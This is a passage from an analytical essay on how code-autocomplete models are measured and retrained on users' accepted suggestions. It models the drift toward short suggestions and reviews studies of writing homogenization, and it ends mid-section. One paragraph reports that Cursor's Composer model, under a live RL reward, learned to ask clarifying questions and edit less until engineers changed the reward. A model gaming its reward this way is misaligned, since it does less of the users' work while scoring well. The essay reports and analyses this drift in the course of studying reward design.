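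*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports tests in which Microsoft counted shown, accepted and dismissed suggestions per user. This helps show whether a higher acceptance rate comes from more accepted suggestions or only from fewer shown. In one test, Microsoft stopped Copilot from bringing back a suggestion that the programmer had already ignored, which could otherwise reappear in a different form. Explicit dismissals fell by 22.4%. Accepted suggestions fell by 1.5% and the text still in the file after five minutes rose by 2.0%, both well within a margin of error of about six points. Programmers had already passed over these suggestions once, so hiding them probably did little harm.

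Even the number of accepted suggestions can be misleading, because it can stay level while users keep less of the suggested text. When Microsoft replaced two of Copilot's models with a single one without changing the editor's other settings, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (up 2.9%, not significant), but the amount of suggested text still in the file after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%.

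Microsoft also tested whether a new model withheld suggestions at the right moments. It replayed recorded moments when programmers had accepted or rejected an earlier model's suggestion, and measured how often the new model made no suggestion at each. After its first round of training, the new model made no suggestion 1.6 times as often at the rejected moments as at the accepted ones. Reinforcement learning raised this ratio to 2.2. A model that made fewer suggestions everywhere would have kept the ratio near 1, so this is good evidence that the new model was learning when not to make a suggestion. The measure still gives an accepted bracket the same weight as an accepted function.

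### Putting a price on attention

Another approach is to reward a model for the time it saves and charge it for the attention it takes. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, did this for ordinary prose. Their reward uses the time it takes to write one character as its unit:

- no suggestion: 0
- accepted suggestion: (1 − α) × length − β
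- ignored suggestion: −α × length − β

Here α is the penalty for reading each character and β is the fixed penalty for looking at the suggestion. The researchers began with 40 milliseconds to read a character, 60 for the eyes to move to the suggestion and back, and 521 to write a character using a device that reads handwriting from muscle signals. Dividing the first two times by the third gives an α of about 0.08 and a β of about 0.12. A ten-character suggestion then scores 9.1 if the user accepts it and −0.9 if the user ignores it.

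The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive when its chance of acceptance exceeds α + β/length. This threshold is 9% for ten characters and 19% for one, so shorter suggestions need a higher chance of acceptance, as they do under the rule of Mozannar and colleagues. But the reward doesn't subtract the time needed to press the acceptance key, so a correct single bracket would still receive a reward of about 0.8.

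Chitnis and colleagues used reinforcement learning because the best moment to show a suggestion can depend on what the user types next. After someone has typed "th", the word could be "this" or "they", and the next letter will settle which. A system that looks ahead can wait for that letter. For a simplified case with two equally likely words, they worked out when waiting is better than guessing. With the values above, waiting is better only if at least eleven letters remain, so the system should guess immediately for most words.

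Their simulations, in which the user made no typing errors and accepted every correct suggestion, supported the same conclusion. The best learned system scored 9.37 per sentence, and a simple rule that showed any suggestion with a probability above 30% scored 9.27, a difference within the margin of error. Another learned system saved the most characters but scored lower because it made more wrong suggestions.

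The researchers then measured how much attending to suggestions delays typing. They had nine people type 42 set sentences with and without suggestions, and compared the time to the next keystroke at nearly 4,000 matching points. A correct suggestion delayed typing by about 9 milliseconds and an incorrect one by about 50, regardless of the suggestion's length. When the researchers included these delays in the reward, the best policy was to show the top suggestion every time, however improbable it was.

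That policy would give a low acceptance rate, and Chitnis and colleagues point out that people don't want suggestions all the time. They concluded that people care about more than typing speed, citing earlier research in which users liked suggestions even when these slowed them down. The experiment also understated how much attention suggestions take. The delays came from keyboard typing, but the reward compared them with the much slower handwriting device. At 200 milliseconds per keystroke, a five-letter suggestion would still need only about a 5% chance of being right to be worth showing. More importantly, the participants were copying sentences and only had to see whether a word matched. A programmer who is still working out what to write may lose a train of thought, and checking six lines of code can take many seconds.

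How readily a model should make suggestions also depends on the user. Some developers told GitHub that next edit suggestions came too soon, while others wanted them immediately and continuously. Cognition, the company behind the Windsurf editor, had some customers who called a model too aggressive and others who found the same model too timid. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* acknowledges that a company can raise its acceptance rate by requiring the model to be more confident before it makes a suggestion, but that this risks a "Captain Obvious" model that appears once an hour. Cognition therefore kept the frequency of predictions constant while it trained the new model to offer more code each time, and added a setting that lets users choose how aggressive the suggestions should be.

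## How retraining on accepted suggestions compounds the preference

Unlike a filter, which only decides which suggestions people see, retraining changes the model that writes them. If a company trains its next model only on accepted suggestions, and people prefer short ones, that model will offer short ones more often. The suggestions people accept from it then train the following model, which shifts further in the same direction, so a small preference can grow large.

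### One round, then ten

At a cursor position x, the current model offers a suggestion y with probability pₜ(y|x), where t counts the rounds of retraining so far. The programmer accepts it with probability a(y|x). A suggestion enters the list of acceptances only if the model offers it and the programmer takes it, so its share of the list is proportional to the product of the two probabilities. With enough data, a model flexible enough to fit the list exactly will offer suggestions in the same proportions:

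pₜ₊₁(y|x) = pₜ(y|x) × a(y|x) / Aₜ(x)

Dividing by Aₜ(x), the overall acceptance rate at that position, makes the new probabilities add up to one. If people keep accepting suggestions at the same rates, each round multiplies by a(y|x) again. After t rounds, a suggestion's probability is proportional to p₀(y|x) × a(y|x)ᵗ, where p₀ is the original model.

Suppose programmers accept 50% of short suggestions, which are 8 characters long, and 30% of long ones, which are 60 characters long. If the original model makes 10% of its suggestions short, then out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers accept 50 of the 100 short ones and 270 of the 900 long ones. Short suggestions make up 50 of the 320 acceptances, so a model retrained on these acceptances makes 15.6% of its suggestions short. Each later round multiplies the ratio of short to long suggestions by the same factor of 50/30, or 5/3.

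| Rounds of retraining | Short suggestions | Acceptance rate | Accepted characters per suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 32% | 16.6 |
| 1 | 16% | 33% | 15.8 |
| 2 | 24% | 35% | 14.7 |
| 4 | 46% | 39% | 11.5 |
| 6 | 70% | 44% | 8.1 |
| 8 | 87% | 47% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 95% | 49% | 4.7 |

A company that tracked only the acceptance rate would see it rise ten times in a row while the amount of accepted text fell by 72%. Even if the company also tracked the amount of accepted text, it might not notice the problem at first, because the first round reduces that amount by about 5%, which is within the margin of error of Microsoft's tests of retained text.

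The drift depends only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, so rates of 5% and 3% would give the same ten-round drift as 50% and 30%. With rates of 33% and 30%, the model would need about 54 rounds to reach 95% short suggestions. If the rates were equal, which is roughly what Meta found for single-line and multi-line suggestions, the mix would not change. If people accepted long suggestions more often, suggestions would get longer. Retraining magnifies any difference in acceptance rates at a given cursor position, but nobody has yet measured that difference well.

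The same arithmetic applies to generic text. If a line that prints an error message is accepted 1.5 times as often as a line that retries the download, the ratio of the first to the second more than doubles in two rounds of retraining.

The calculation assumes that each round uses a new log. Ten models trained on the first log would all offer short suggestions 15.6% of the time. The calculation also assumes that people's preferences stay fixed, although *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies users whose preferences drift towards the model's output. It treats each cursor position separately, but a real model uses the same parameters at every position, so learning to give short suggestions at one may shorten them at others. Easy code, where people accept more suggestions, also supplies more of the log, so a model that can't fit everything will fit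 that code best.

### Choosing among several outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a similar loop in which people choose among several outputs. Their main example is the image generator Midjourney, which produces four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices.

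In their model, the user sees K outputs and picks output x with probability e^r(x) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all K. The reward r(x) is a number that stands for how much people like the output. The next model trains only on the picks, which gives

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × H(x),

where H(x) is larger for outputs with a higher reward but always stays below K. With two outputs to choose from, no output's probability can more than double in one round. As K grows, H(x) approaches e^r(x) divided by its average over the model's outputs.

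This limit is the accept-or-reject update with e^r in place of a. Accepting or rejecting one suggestion at a time therefore shifts the model as strongly as choosing among an unlimited number of outputs. In the example, accept-or-reject raises the share of short suggestions from 10% to 15.6% in the first round, while a choice between two suggestions would raise it to 12.3% and a choice among four to 13.8%. After ten rounds, the share is 95% with accept-or-reject and would be 54% with a choice between two.

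The difference arises because a programmer who rejects a single suggestion adds nothing to the training data, while a user who has to pick one of two may add a suggestion they don't want. At the start, two randomly drawn suggestions are both long 81% of the time, so the user has to add a long example even if they want neither. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) puts both kinds of selection into one framework and notes that developers may need to remove duplicates from the selected outputs to keep them varied.

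Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × Var(e^r) / e^r*,

where Var is the variance across the model's outputs and r* is the highest reward that the original model can reach. The more the outputs differ in reward, the more there is for selection to work on. For accept-or-reject, the relation is exact: the acceptance rate rises by the variance of a divided by the current rate. In the example, the variance starts at 0.0036. Dividing by 0.32 gives 0.011, which is the rise from 32% to 33.1% in the first round.

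They also proved that the variance eventually falls to zero and the average reward reaches its maximum, though the variance need not fall steadily. In the example, it rises to 0.01 when half the suggestions are short, then drops to 0.002 by round ten. The drift is therefore slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end.

If the original model gives the highest-reward outputs some probability, the retraining loop converges on those outputs, in their original proportions. For example, if twenty short suggestions tie for the highest acceptance rate, all twenty remain, as common relative to one another as they were at the start. Selection alone can't introduce a suggestion that the original model would never make, however useful.

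Reinforcement learning may preserve less of this variety. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies language models trained with rewards for correct answers. It proves, in a simplified setting, that a correct answer is more likely to gain probability if it already had a high probability. If autocomplete behaves the same way, the most common of the twenty suggestions would tend to displace the others, even though people like them all equally.

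### The weakening penalty

Developers often train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, known as RLHF. They train the model to earn a high reward but penalise it for moving away from a starting model. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model.

KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and β sets how heavily the difference counts. The best solution gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β).

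After t rounds of retraining with very large K, each output's probability is proportional to p₀ × e^(tr). This matches the RLHF formula, p₀ × e^(r/β), when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of retraining therefore produce the same model as a single run of RLHF with a penalty one-tenth as strong as the penalty for one round. A developer using RLHF can choose β and keep it fixed, but a company that keeps retraining on acceptances lowers the effective β each time, probably without anyone deciding to.

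In the example, the reward is the natural logarithm of the acceptance probability. Moving from 10% to 95% short suggestions raises the average reward by 0.43 and produces a KL divergence of 1.99. With β at 1, the penalty would far exceed the gain, but with β at 0.1 it is only 0.2, so the move is worthwhile.

These results all concern the reward that governs people's choices, which may differ from what helps them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines loops in which attackers select some of the training data. The users' reward rises if it is positively correlated with the preference behind the selection, but may fall if the correlation is negative.

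In autocomplete, acceptance can be negatively correlated with the amount of text delivered, even without an attacker. In the example, a short suggestion delivers an average of 4 accepted characters each time it is shown and a long one delivers 18, but people accept the short one more often. Each round of selecting for acceptance therefore reduces the amount of text delivered. Weighting each acceptance by the number of characters that stay in the file could reverse the drift here, though that measure also has faults.

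### How much reference data hold back

Few companies would train only on accepted suggestions. If a fraction η of the training data consists of accepted suggestions and the rest is reference data with a distribution q, the update becomes

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − η) × q + η × (pₜ × a / Aₜ).

Suppose that 10% of the suggestions in the reference data are short, as in the original model. The loop then settles at a mix that depends on η:

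| Accepted suggestions in the training data (η) | Short suggestions | Acceptance rate | Accepted characters per suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 34% | 15.3 |
| 70% | 39% | 38% | 12.5 |
| 80% | 57% | 41% | 10.0 |
| 90% | 78% | 46% | 7.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 4.0 |

Retraining on half reference data prevents most of the damage, but reducing the reference data to a tenth leaves little protection. The difference is large because there is a threshold when accepted suggestions make up 60% of the training data. While short suggestions are rare, selection multiplies their share by nearly 5/3, and mixing in reference data then multiplies the result by η, the fraction of the data that comes from accepted suggestions. If η is below 60%, the combined factor is less than one, so short suggestions would die out if the reference data did not keep supplying them. Above 60%, they can spread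 without that supply until they have displaced many of the long ones.

Selection moves the mix in this example, and the reference data offset its effect. If people accepted both kinds equally often, the short share would stay at 10% for any η. Ferbach and colleagues found something similar for more realistic models. Without selection, a model retrained on real and generated data returns to its best fit to the real data, if it starts close to that fit and can match the real data well enough. Once people select among the generated data, the real distribution is generally no longer a fixed point of retraining.

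When training mixes selected and reference data, they proved that the average reward stays above its level in the reference data. They also limited how far the model can drift, but only if the selected data make up less than 1/K of the total, or less than a quarter for a choice among four pictures. Their limit doesn't help with accept-or-reject, which corresponds to an unlimited K, but the same reasoning gives one based on the factor of 5/3. With η at 50%, no suggestion can become more than three times as common as it is in the reference data. Short suggestions therefore can't exceed 30%, and they settle at 19%.

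Clean reference data may be difficult to find, because accepted suggestions end up in files that companies later collect as human-written code. If a fifth of the supposed reference half came from accepted suggestions, η would be 60%, and the short share would settle at 27% instead of 19%. These files can also contain suggestions from a competitor's tool. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies loops of this kind, in which two models learn partly from each other's output.

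Even clean code has no natural suggestion length, so developers have to decide where each training example begins and ends. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes how JetBrains did this for its completion models. The company cut examples from open-source code at sensible boundaries, such as the end of a function or loop body, and capped them at 700 characters. After training on these examples, the model wrote seven or eight lines on average instead of 16. Further training, in which another language model scored the suggestions, brought their length closer to that of the original code.

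User acceptance played no part in that change, so shorter suggestions in a product don't prove that an acceptance loop is at work. The shorter suggestions weren't a sign of decline either, since the share of the multi-language model's suggestions that exactly matched the original code rose from 18% to 30% after the first stage and to 43% after the second.

### Experiments with simulated users

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on small artificial datasets and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In one artificial dataset, the points formed eight clusters, and the reward was highest near the centre of one. When the model trained only on selected points, the other seven clusters disappeared. When half the training data was real, the model favoured the rewarded cluster but kept the rest.

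In the CIFAR-10 experiment, an image generator was first trained on 50,000 real pictures. In each of ten rounds, it produced 50,000 new ones, and simulated choices, with an image classifier in place of users, kept 2,500 for the next round of training. When the reward was the classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. This confirms the formula but is hardly surprising, because the reward directly favoured aeroplanes.

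A second reward, closer to the case of autocomplete, measured how confident the classifier was in its best guess. It didn't explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was surer about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. Acceptance could act on length in the same way, since users who press Tab aren't explicitly choosing short suggestions. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

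These experiments show that neural networks can follow the predicted path even though they only approximate the data. They don't test the assumption that people apply the same rule in every round, because the classifier's rule was fixed. A programmer may tire of a suggestion after seeing it fifty times, or learn to press Tab without reading.

### What companies have disclosed

GitHub's use of Copilot data has moved closer to the loop described here. In July 2023, GitHub (2023) reported using engagement data to tune ranking and sorting and to write prompts. Individual subscribers could opt in to having their code used for training, but since April 2026 they have had to opt out to prevent it. GitHub announced this change in March 2026 for the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, but not for Business or Enterprise customers. The announcement lists "outputs accepted or modified by you" among the data that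 GitHub may use, along with the surrounding code, file names and ratings.

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* adds that affiliates such as Microsoft may use the data to train models, subject to the same opt-outs. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories as stored on its servers, but their code can enter the training data when someone works on it with Copilot.

GitHub credited Microsoft employees' data with higher acceptance rates, but it gave no figures and named no other measure of improvement. In the worked example, the acceptance rate also rises in every round, while the model delivers less text.

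The words "or modified" may matter a good deal, because if GitHub trains on the text as the programmer left it, the data include corrections that the old model didn't make, and the simple update no longer applies. This text is somewhere between accepted suggestions and reference data. GitHub's announcement doesn't specify whether it uses the original suggestions or the edited text, or what share of the training data comes from users.

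Acceptances appear to affect the training of Copilot's current inline model only indirectly. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that using simple rules to pick good examples from recorded sessions did not improve training, because a recorded outcome doesn't establish that a suggestion was coherent or well made. Microsoft instead had a large language model judge each suggestion and used its verdict as the reward. An automated process adjusted the judge's instructions over 24 rounds to bring its verdicts closer to recorded acceptances and dismissals. The judge could therefore inherit some of programmers' preference for short suggestions, but its instructions also contain 14 quality criteria that acceptance alone would not enforce.

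Copilot's training uses the output of earlier models. To teach the model to make several related edits, Microsoft took examples with one edit and had its best existing model add more, up to ten in total. Automatic checks removed malformed edits and an automated judge screened the examples for quality, so software, not users pressing Tab, selected the examples at this step.

Microsoft still got suggestions that were too short when it let a model trained mainly for edits take over ordinary completion. Accepted suggestions fell by 22%, and the text still in the file after 30 seconds fell by 19%. The engineers suspected that people were accepting promising beginnings and then rewriting them because the rest was missing.

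They had a language model rewrite 908 short suggestions as longer, complete ones, and put ten copies of each into the training data. They also added a judge that failed incomplete suggestions, such as a function's opening line without its body. The average edit grew from 38 to 59 inserted characters. Much like the reference data in the example, the rewrites supplied long suggestions that the model was not producing itself. Several later versions still lost a significant amount of retained text, so length was probably not the only problem.

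Cursor is closest to the loop in the worked example, because its completion model learns directly from what users accept and reject. Under the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues describe, a short suggestion with a 50% chance of acceptance earns 0.25 on average, and a longer one with a 30% chance earns 0.05. Both are better than showing nothing, but a model that maximised this reward would always choose the short one. The actual reward takes size into account, which could make the longer suggestion score higher. A single training step also probably changes the model much less than the complete refit in the example, so ten steps at Cursor are not equivalent to ten rounds in the table.

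Some evidence of drift comes from Composer, a related Cursor model that carries out whole coding tasks and can receive an update every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar training loop. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, and its rate of editing began to fall. The engineers noticed the fall and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate. Asking questions differs from writing short completions, but the case shows that a live loop can shift a model towards low-risk responses that do less of the work, and that a company can catch the drift if it monitors the right quantity.

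No company appears to have published round-by-round results for an autocomplete model retrained on acceptances. Cursor reported only the combined result of its training, and not how the length of suggestions changed.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open reproduction, describes a modified editor plug-in that records an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user types something else or waits ten seconds. The team didn't have enough real users, so it replaced them with a language model that scored suggestions from 0 to 10. The reproduction therefore doesn't show how retraining on real users' acceptances changes the suggestions.

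The team trained a small code model on 3,000 Python examples, after removing those with very short completions, and used no KL penalty. The model's average score on 1,000 test examples rose from 4.5 to 6.9, passing that of a model about twenty times larger. The team used the same kind of score for both the reward and the test, and did not report the length or variety of the suggestions.

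## How suggestions change what people accept and write

The worked example of retraining assumed that programmers accepted 50% of short suggestions and 30% of long ones in every round. Real users may come to check suggestions less carefully, and what they write themselves may become more like what the tool suggests. Less checking changes which suggestions are logged as accepted. A shift in people's own writing also affects the log, and it changes the text that a company would use as reference data.

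### Accepting with less checking

The most direct evidence on whether people check suggestions comes from the experiment in which Hutchison and colleagues planted wrong suggestions among the right ones. The students were taking a first-year Java course and had an hour to solve one standard problem. Their tool, Clover, suggested one line at a time, and nobody had warned them about the planted lines. A student failed a check by accepting a planted line and leaving it unchanged, and passed by ignoring it or editing it straight away.

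Students who pressed Tab often were also more likely to accept planted lines. The correlation was 0.73, which is too large to attribute to chance; with 55 students, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.84. The correlation between pressing Tab and the number of tests a student's program passed was only −0.10, with an interval from about −0.36 to 0.17. The class was therefore too small to show whether accepting suggestions often helped, hurt or made no difference to the number of tests passed.

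Frequent acceptance alone would produce part of the larger correlation, so a better measure of checking would be the gap between how often each student accepted right lines and how often they accepted wrong ones. A student who accepts 60% of the right lines is checking them if they accept only 10% of the wrong ones, but not if they accept 60% of those too. Still, the correlation counts against the reassuring explanation that students pressed Tab often mainly because they were good at recognising correct code, since frequent users of Tab would then have caught most of the planted lines.

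Students who paused longer before acting accepted somewhat fewer planted lines (−0.26, just short of statistical significance for a group this size). Those who ran their programs more often tended to accept more planted lines. Some students may have relied on tests to catch errors, which can be sensible. But a log that ends when the student presses Tab would record a wrong line as a success before the test had run.

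The experiment compared students with one another during a single session, so it can't show that using autocomplete makes anyone less careful. Showing that would require measuring the same people over weeks or months, preferably with a comparison group that didn't use the tool.

Surveys suggest that incomplete checking is common outside classrooms too. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of 116 respondents reported thoroughly reading every line of AI-generated code before running it, and all but one had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The survey covered AI-generated code in general, including code from chat tools, and people may misreport their own habits. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a gap between what developers reported and what editor logs showed. Two years of logs from 800 developers showed that AI users wrote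 and deleted much more code, while 62 professionals who answered a survey noticed little change apart from higher productivity.

Checking suggestions less can slow the drift toward short ones. Suppose the programmers in the worked example accept half of all suggestions without looking and judge the rest as before. They then accept 75% of the short ones and 65% of the long ones. The ratio between the two rates, which drives the drift, falls from 1.67 to 1.15, and after ten rounds of retraining 32% of suggestions are short instead of 95%. Accepting suggestions without looking mostly preserves what the model already offers, including its mistakes.

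The result is very different if programmers stop checking short suggestions but still check long ones, perhaps because a single grey line looks harmless. If they accept half of the short ones without looking, the acceptance rates become 75% for short suggestions and 30% for long ones. After four rounds, short suggestions make up 81% of the total, compared with 46% in the original example. Clover offered only single lines, so the experiment can't show which of these cases is closer to reality.

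### Shorter, more predictable and more alike

People's writing could move towards the suggestions by becoming shorter, more predictable (a model could guess more of the words), or more alike from person to person. These changes are easy to confuse, but none implies the others. If everyone left out adjectives, their texts would be shorter but could differ as much as before. A keyboard that learned each person's habits could make everyone's writing more predictable without making any two people's writing more alike.

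Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, tested how suggestions affect the length and predictability of what people write. They had 109 people use their phones to write captions for twelve photographs, with a keyboard that could suggest three words at a time. Each person wrote four captions with suggestions always visible, four without any, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the model was confident. The instructions asked for specific and accurate captions and offered a bonus for the best. A word counted as predictable if it was among the model's top three guesses before the writer typed its first letter. The researchers applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions.

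| Suggestions | Words per caption | Predictable words | Unpredictable words | Share predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 14.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 55% |
| Always shown | 13.9 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 61% |
| Shown only when confident | 13.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 57% |

Constant suggestions shortened captions by about 0.8 words, or 5% (95% interval 0.2 to 1.4 words). They reduced the number of unpredictable words per caption by about 1.1, or 17% (interval 0.7 to 1.6). The effect on predictability is larger and more certain than the effect on length. Many filters show suggestions only when the model is confident. Captions written that way were the shortest of all, though the difference from constant suggestions could be due to chance.

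Arnold and colleagues propose two explanations. A writer might replace an unexpected word with a suggested one, such as "man" for "hitter", which leaves the length unchanged. Or a suggestion might lead the writer to skip a word. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested, tap it, and leave out "green". In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the keyboard would have suggested, at least once, the word after the one the writer was about to type. This doesn't show how often suggestions actually made writers skip words. Captions written with constant suggestions also had about 0.3 fewer adjectives each, which fits the skipping explanation, but the researchers looked for this only after seeing the main results.

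The increase in predictability would make the model look better than it is. The same model's three guesses included the next word 55% of the time in captions written without its help and 61% of the time in captions written with it. A company that evaluated its keyboard on text from its own users would count the six-point difference as accuracy.

Asking users wouldn't reveal the loss either. When asked which keyboard helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, participants chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one with no suggestions 20 times. They had some reason to, because suggestions reduced typing errors and, for most people, made writing faster. The experiment covered only one-sentence captions, and the model was trained on the same kind of caption. Arnold and colleagues don't claim that commercial keyboards have effects of this size. They also didn't compare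 different people's captions, so the experiment can't show whether suggestions made people's writing more alike.

### Essays from two countries

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) compared writing with and without AI suggestions in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write three short pieces in English, about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking for leave from work. They randomly chose 65 of the 118 participants to receive grey suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which participants could accept by pressing Tab. They then converted each piece into an embedding and measured how similar the embeddings were for pieces on the same topic.

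The average similarity between Indian and American pieces was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Pieces by writers from the same country also became more similar, by 0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the United States. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the writer's country fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. For the emails, which contain no local dishes or festivals that would reveal the country, it fell from 83% to 60%.

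The effect was probably real, but the paper's statistics make its size look more certain than it is. The main test treated nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent observations, although only 118 people wrote the essays and each essay appeared in dozens of pairs. One person with an unusual style could therefore shift many of the scores.

The essays became more alike but not shorter. All four groups wrote about the same amount, probably because of a 50-word minimum. Indian participants used a more varied vocabulary with suggestions than without, which brought them closer to the Americans. A company that monitored only the length and vocabulary variety of each text would have missed that the essays were becoming more alike.

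Other AI writing tools have also made people's writing more similar. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which writing with a model made argumentative essays by different authors less diverse, and one by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike. The effect on length can be the opposite of autocomplete's. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that access to an AI writing tool made petitions longer, with more complicated and varied vocabularies. That tool wasn't autocomplete, so its users weren't accepting a few words at a time.

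### The same question in code

Recent studies of code also distinguish length from similarity, though they cover AI assistants in general. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave 20 programmers four tasks each, two with Copilot's chat assistant and two without any outside help. On the tasks that called for an efficient algorithm, solutions written with the assistant were significantly more similar to one another, but the number of distinct ideas was about the same.

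The assisted programs were also longer, averaging 75 lines compared with 46. Some of that gap may reflect unfinished work, because only 19 of the 40 unassisted solutions ran without errors, compared with 35 of the 40 assisted ones. The researchers had switched off inline completion for the experiment. In trial runs, it had offered complete or nearly complete solutions before participants could think for themselves, and some participants complained that this narrowed the ideas they explored. Their complaints suggest that the completions influenced them, but this evidence comes only from the trial runs.

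In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs that people had submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so differences between programs mostly reflect people's choices. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the text of the programs became more alike, but the methods they used did not. Variable names and the code for loading data and drawing charts converged the most, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not become more alike.

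The clearest example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Programmers had long favored 42 as a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used 42. Its share had been growing by 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT, and grew by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. Burtch gives the later rate as 0.9, but that is the amount by which the rate increased.

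People who had competed before ChatGPT also began writing programs more like their rivals', so new contestants who rely heavily on AI can't explain the whole pattern. The average distance between these earlier competitors' programs and others in the same contest fell by 0.032, on a measure that had averaged about 0.78 across contests. The change is small, and its timing doesn't prove that AI caused it.

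*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) found a similar trend in naming across GitHub. Among about 1.1 million repositories in six programming languages, recent ones used less varied names, with marked declines in variety around 2023 and 2024 in several languages. Repositories whose records mentioned an AI tool tended to use longer names, so here too the convergence wasn't toward shorter text. *code_transformed* (2025) reports a related decline in single-letter names, which most language models avoid.

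*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) found no such convergence in 50 long-lived projects. Between 2021 and 2026, functions became less similar in the Java projects and showed no significant change in similarity in the Python ones. This doesn't contradict the other findings, because the study compared functions within each project, and much of the code in an old project may predate AI tools. But it does show that convergence isn't visible everywhere, even in projects where coding agents have been used.

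### Resistance and editing

People reject most suggestions, often without appearing to consider them. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 12.3%. They dismissed 69% of the rest within half a second, usually by continuing to type. Even so, accepted text made up 53% of the average essay by Indian participants and 42% of the average essay by Americans. This was possible because a new suggestion could appear at every brief pause. A low acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that a tool has little influence.

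Participants resisted the tool's suggestions most when choosing the subject of an essay. Its first suggestions for a public figure were almost always Western, and no Indian participant ended up writing about the first person it suggested. The suggestions had more influence on the details. Indian participants who described Diwali without suggestions often wrote about its religious meaning and worship rituals, while those with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Similarly, the Kaggle contestants kept their own methods while their variable names and seeds converged. Burtch argues that people keep control of the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model.

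Acceptance also rose as each essay went on, from 9.2% of suggestions in the first third to 15.9% in the last. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the tool did better once it had more text to work from. Acceptance would also have risen if participants were getting tired or used to pressing Tab.

People can still resist a suggestion after accepting it. Participants changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in about 60% of the essays. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) tracked what 1,141 developers did with code completions they had accepted. The developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. They mostly either kept a completion nearly whole or removed it, and in 36% of cases their own additions made up less than 5% of the final code. The dataset includes only completions that developers edited, so it can't show how often they leave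 one untouched. It may also miss heavy rewrites, because the researchers discarded later versions that no longer resembled the original.

When a developer accepts a bad suggestion and then deletes it, the next model can learn from the deletion only if the log tracks what happens to the code after the Tab press. If developers mostly keep or delete whole completions, the log will contain few corrections, and training on edited text will restore less variety than one might expect.

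Suggestions therefore seem to have a real but modest effect on what people accept and write, and they push more towards generic text than towards short text. Controlled experiments support the claim that suggestions make people's prose more predictable and more alike while they are using them. The evidence that suggestions make writing shorter is much weaker. It comes mainly from one experiment with captions, and the programs and petitions people wrote with assistance were longer. The evidence that people check less as they get used to autocomplete is weaker still, because no study here tracked the same users' checking over time.

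In the caption experiment, suggestions raised the predictable share from 55% to 61%. To find out whether this modest effect compounds, researchers would have to retrain the keyboard on the new captions, give it back to the writers, and see whether the share rose again.

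## When repeated retraining settles, and on what

When a model is repeatedly retrained on people's responses, it settles if each round changes it less than the round before. If the changes grow instead, the model runs to an extreme or swings back and forth. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the theory of performative prediction, which gives a condition that guarantees retraining will settle. The theory also shows that a model can settle far from the best one.

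### Stable models and best models

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Deploying the model produces data with a distribution D(θ), which for autocomplete would be the log that people generate while using it. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The average loss on the model's own data is its performative risk:

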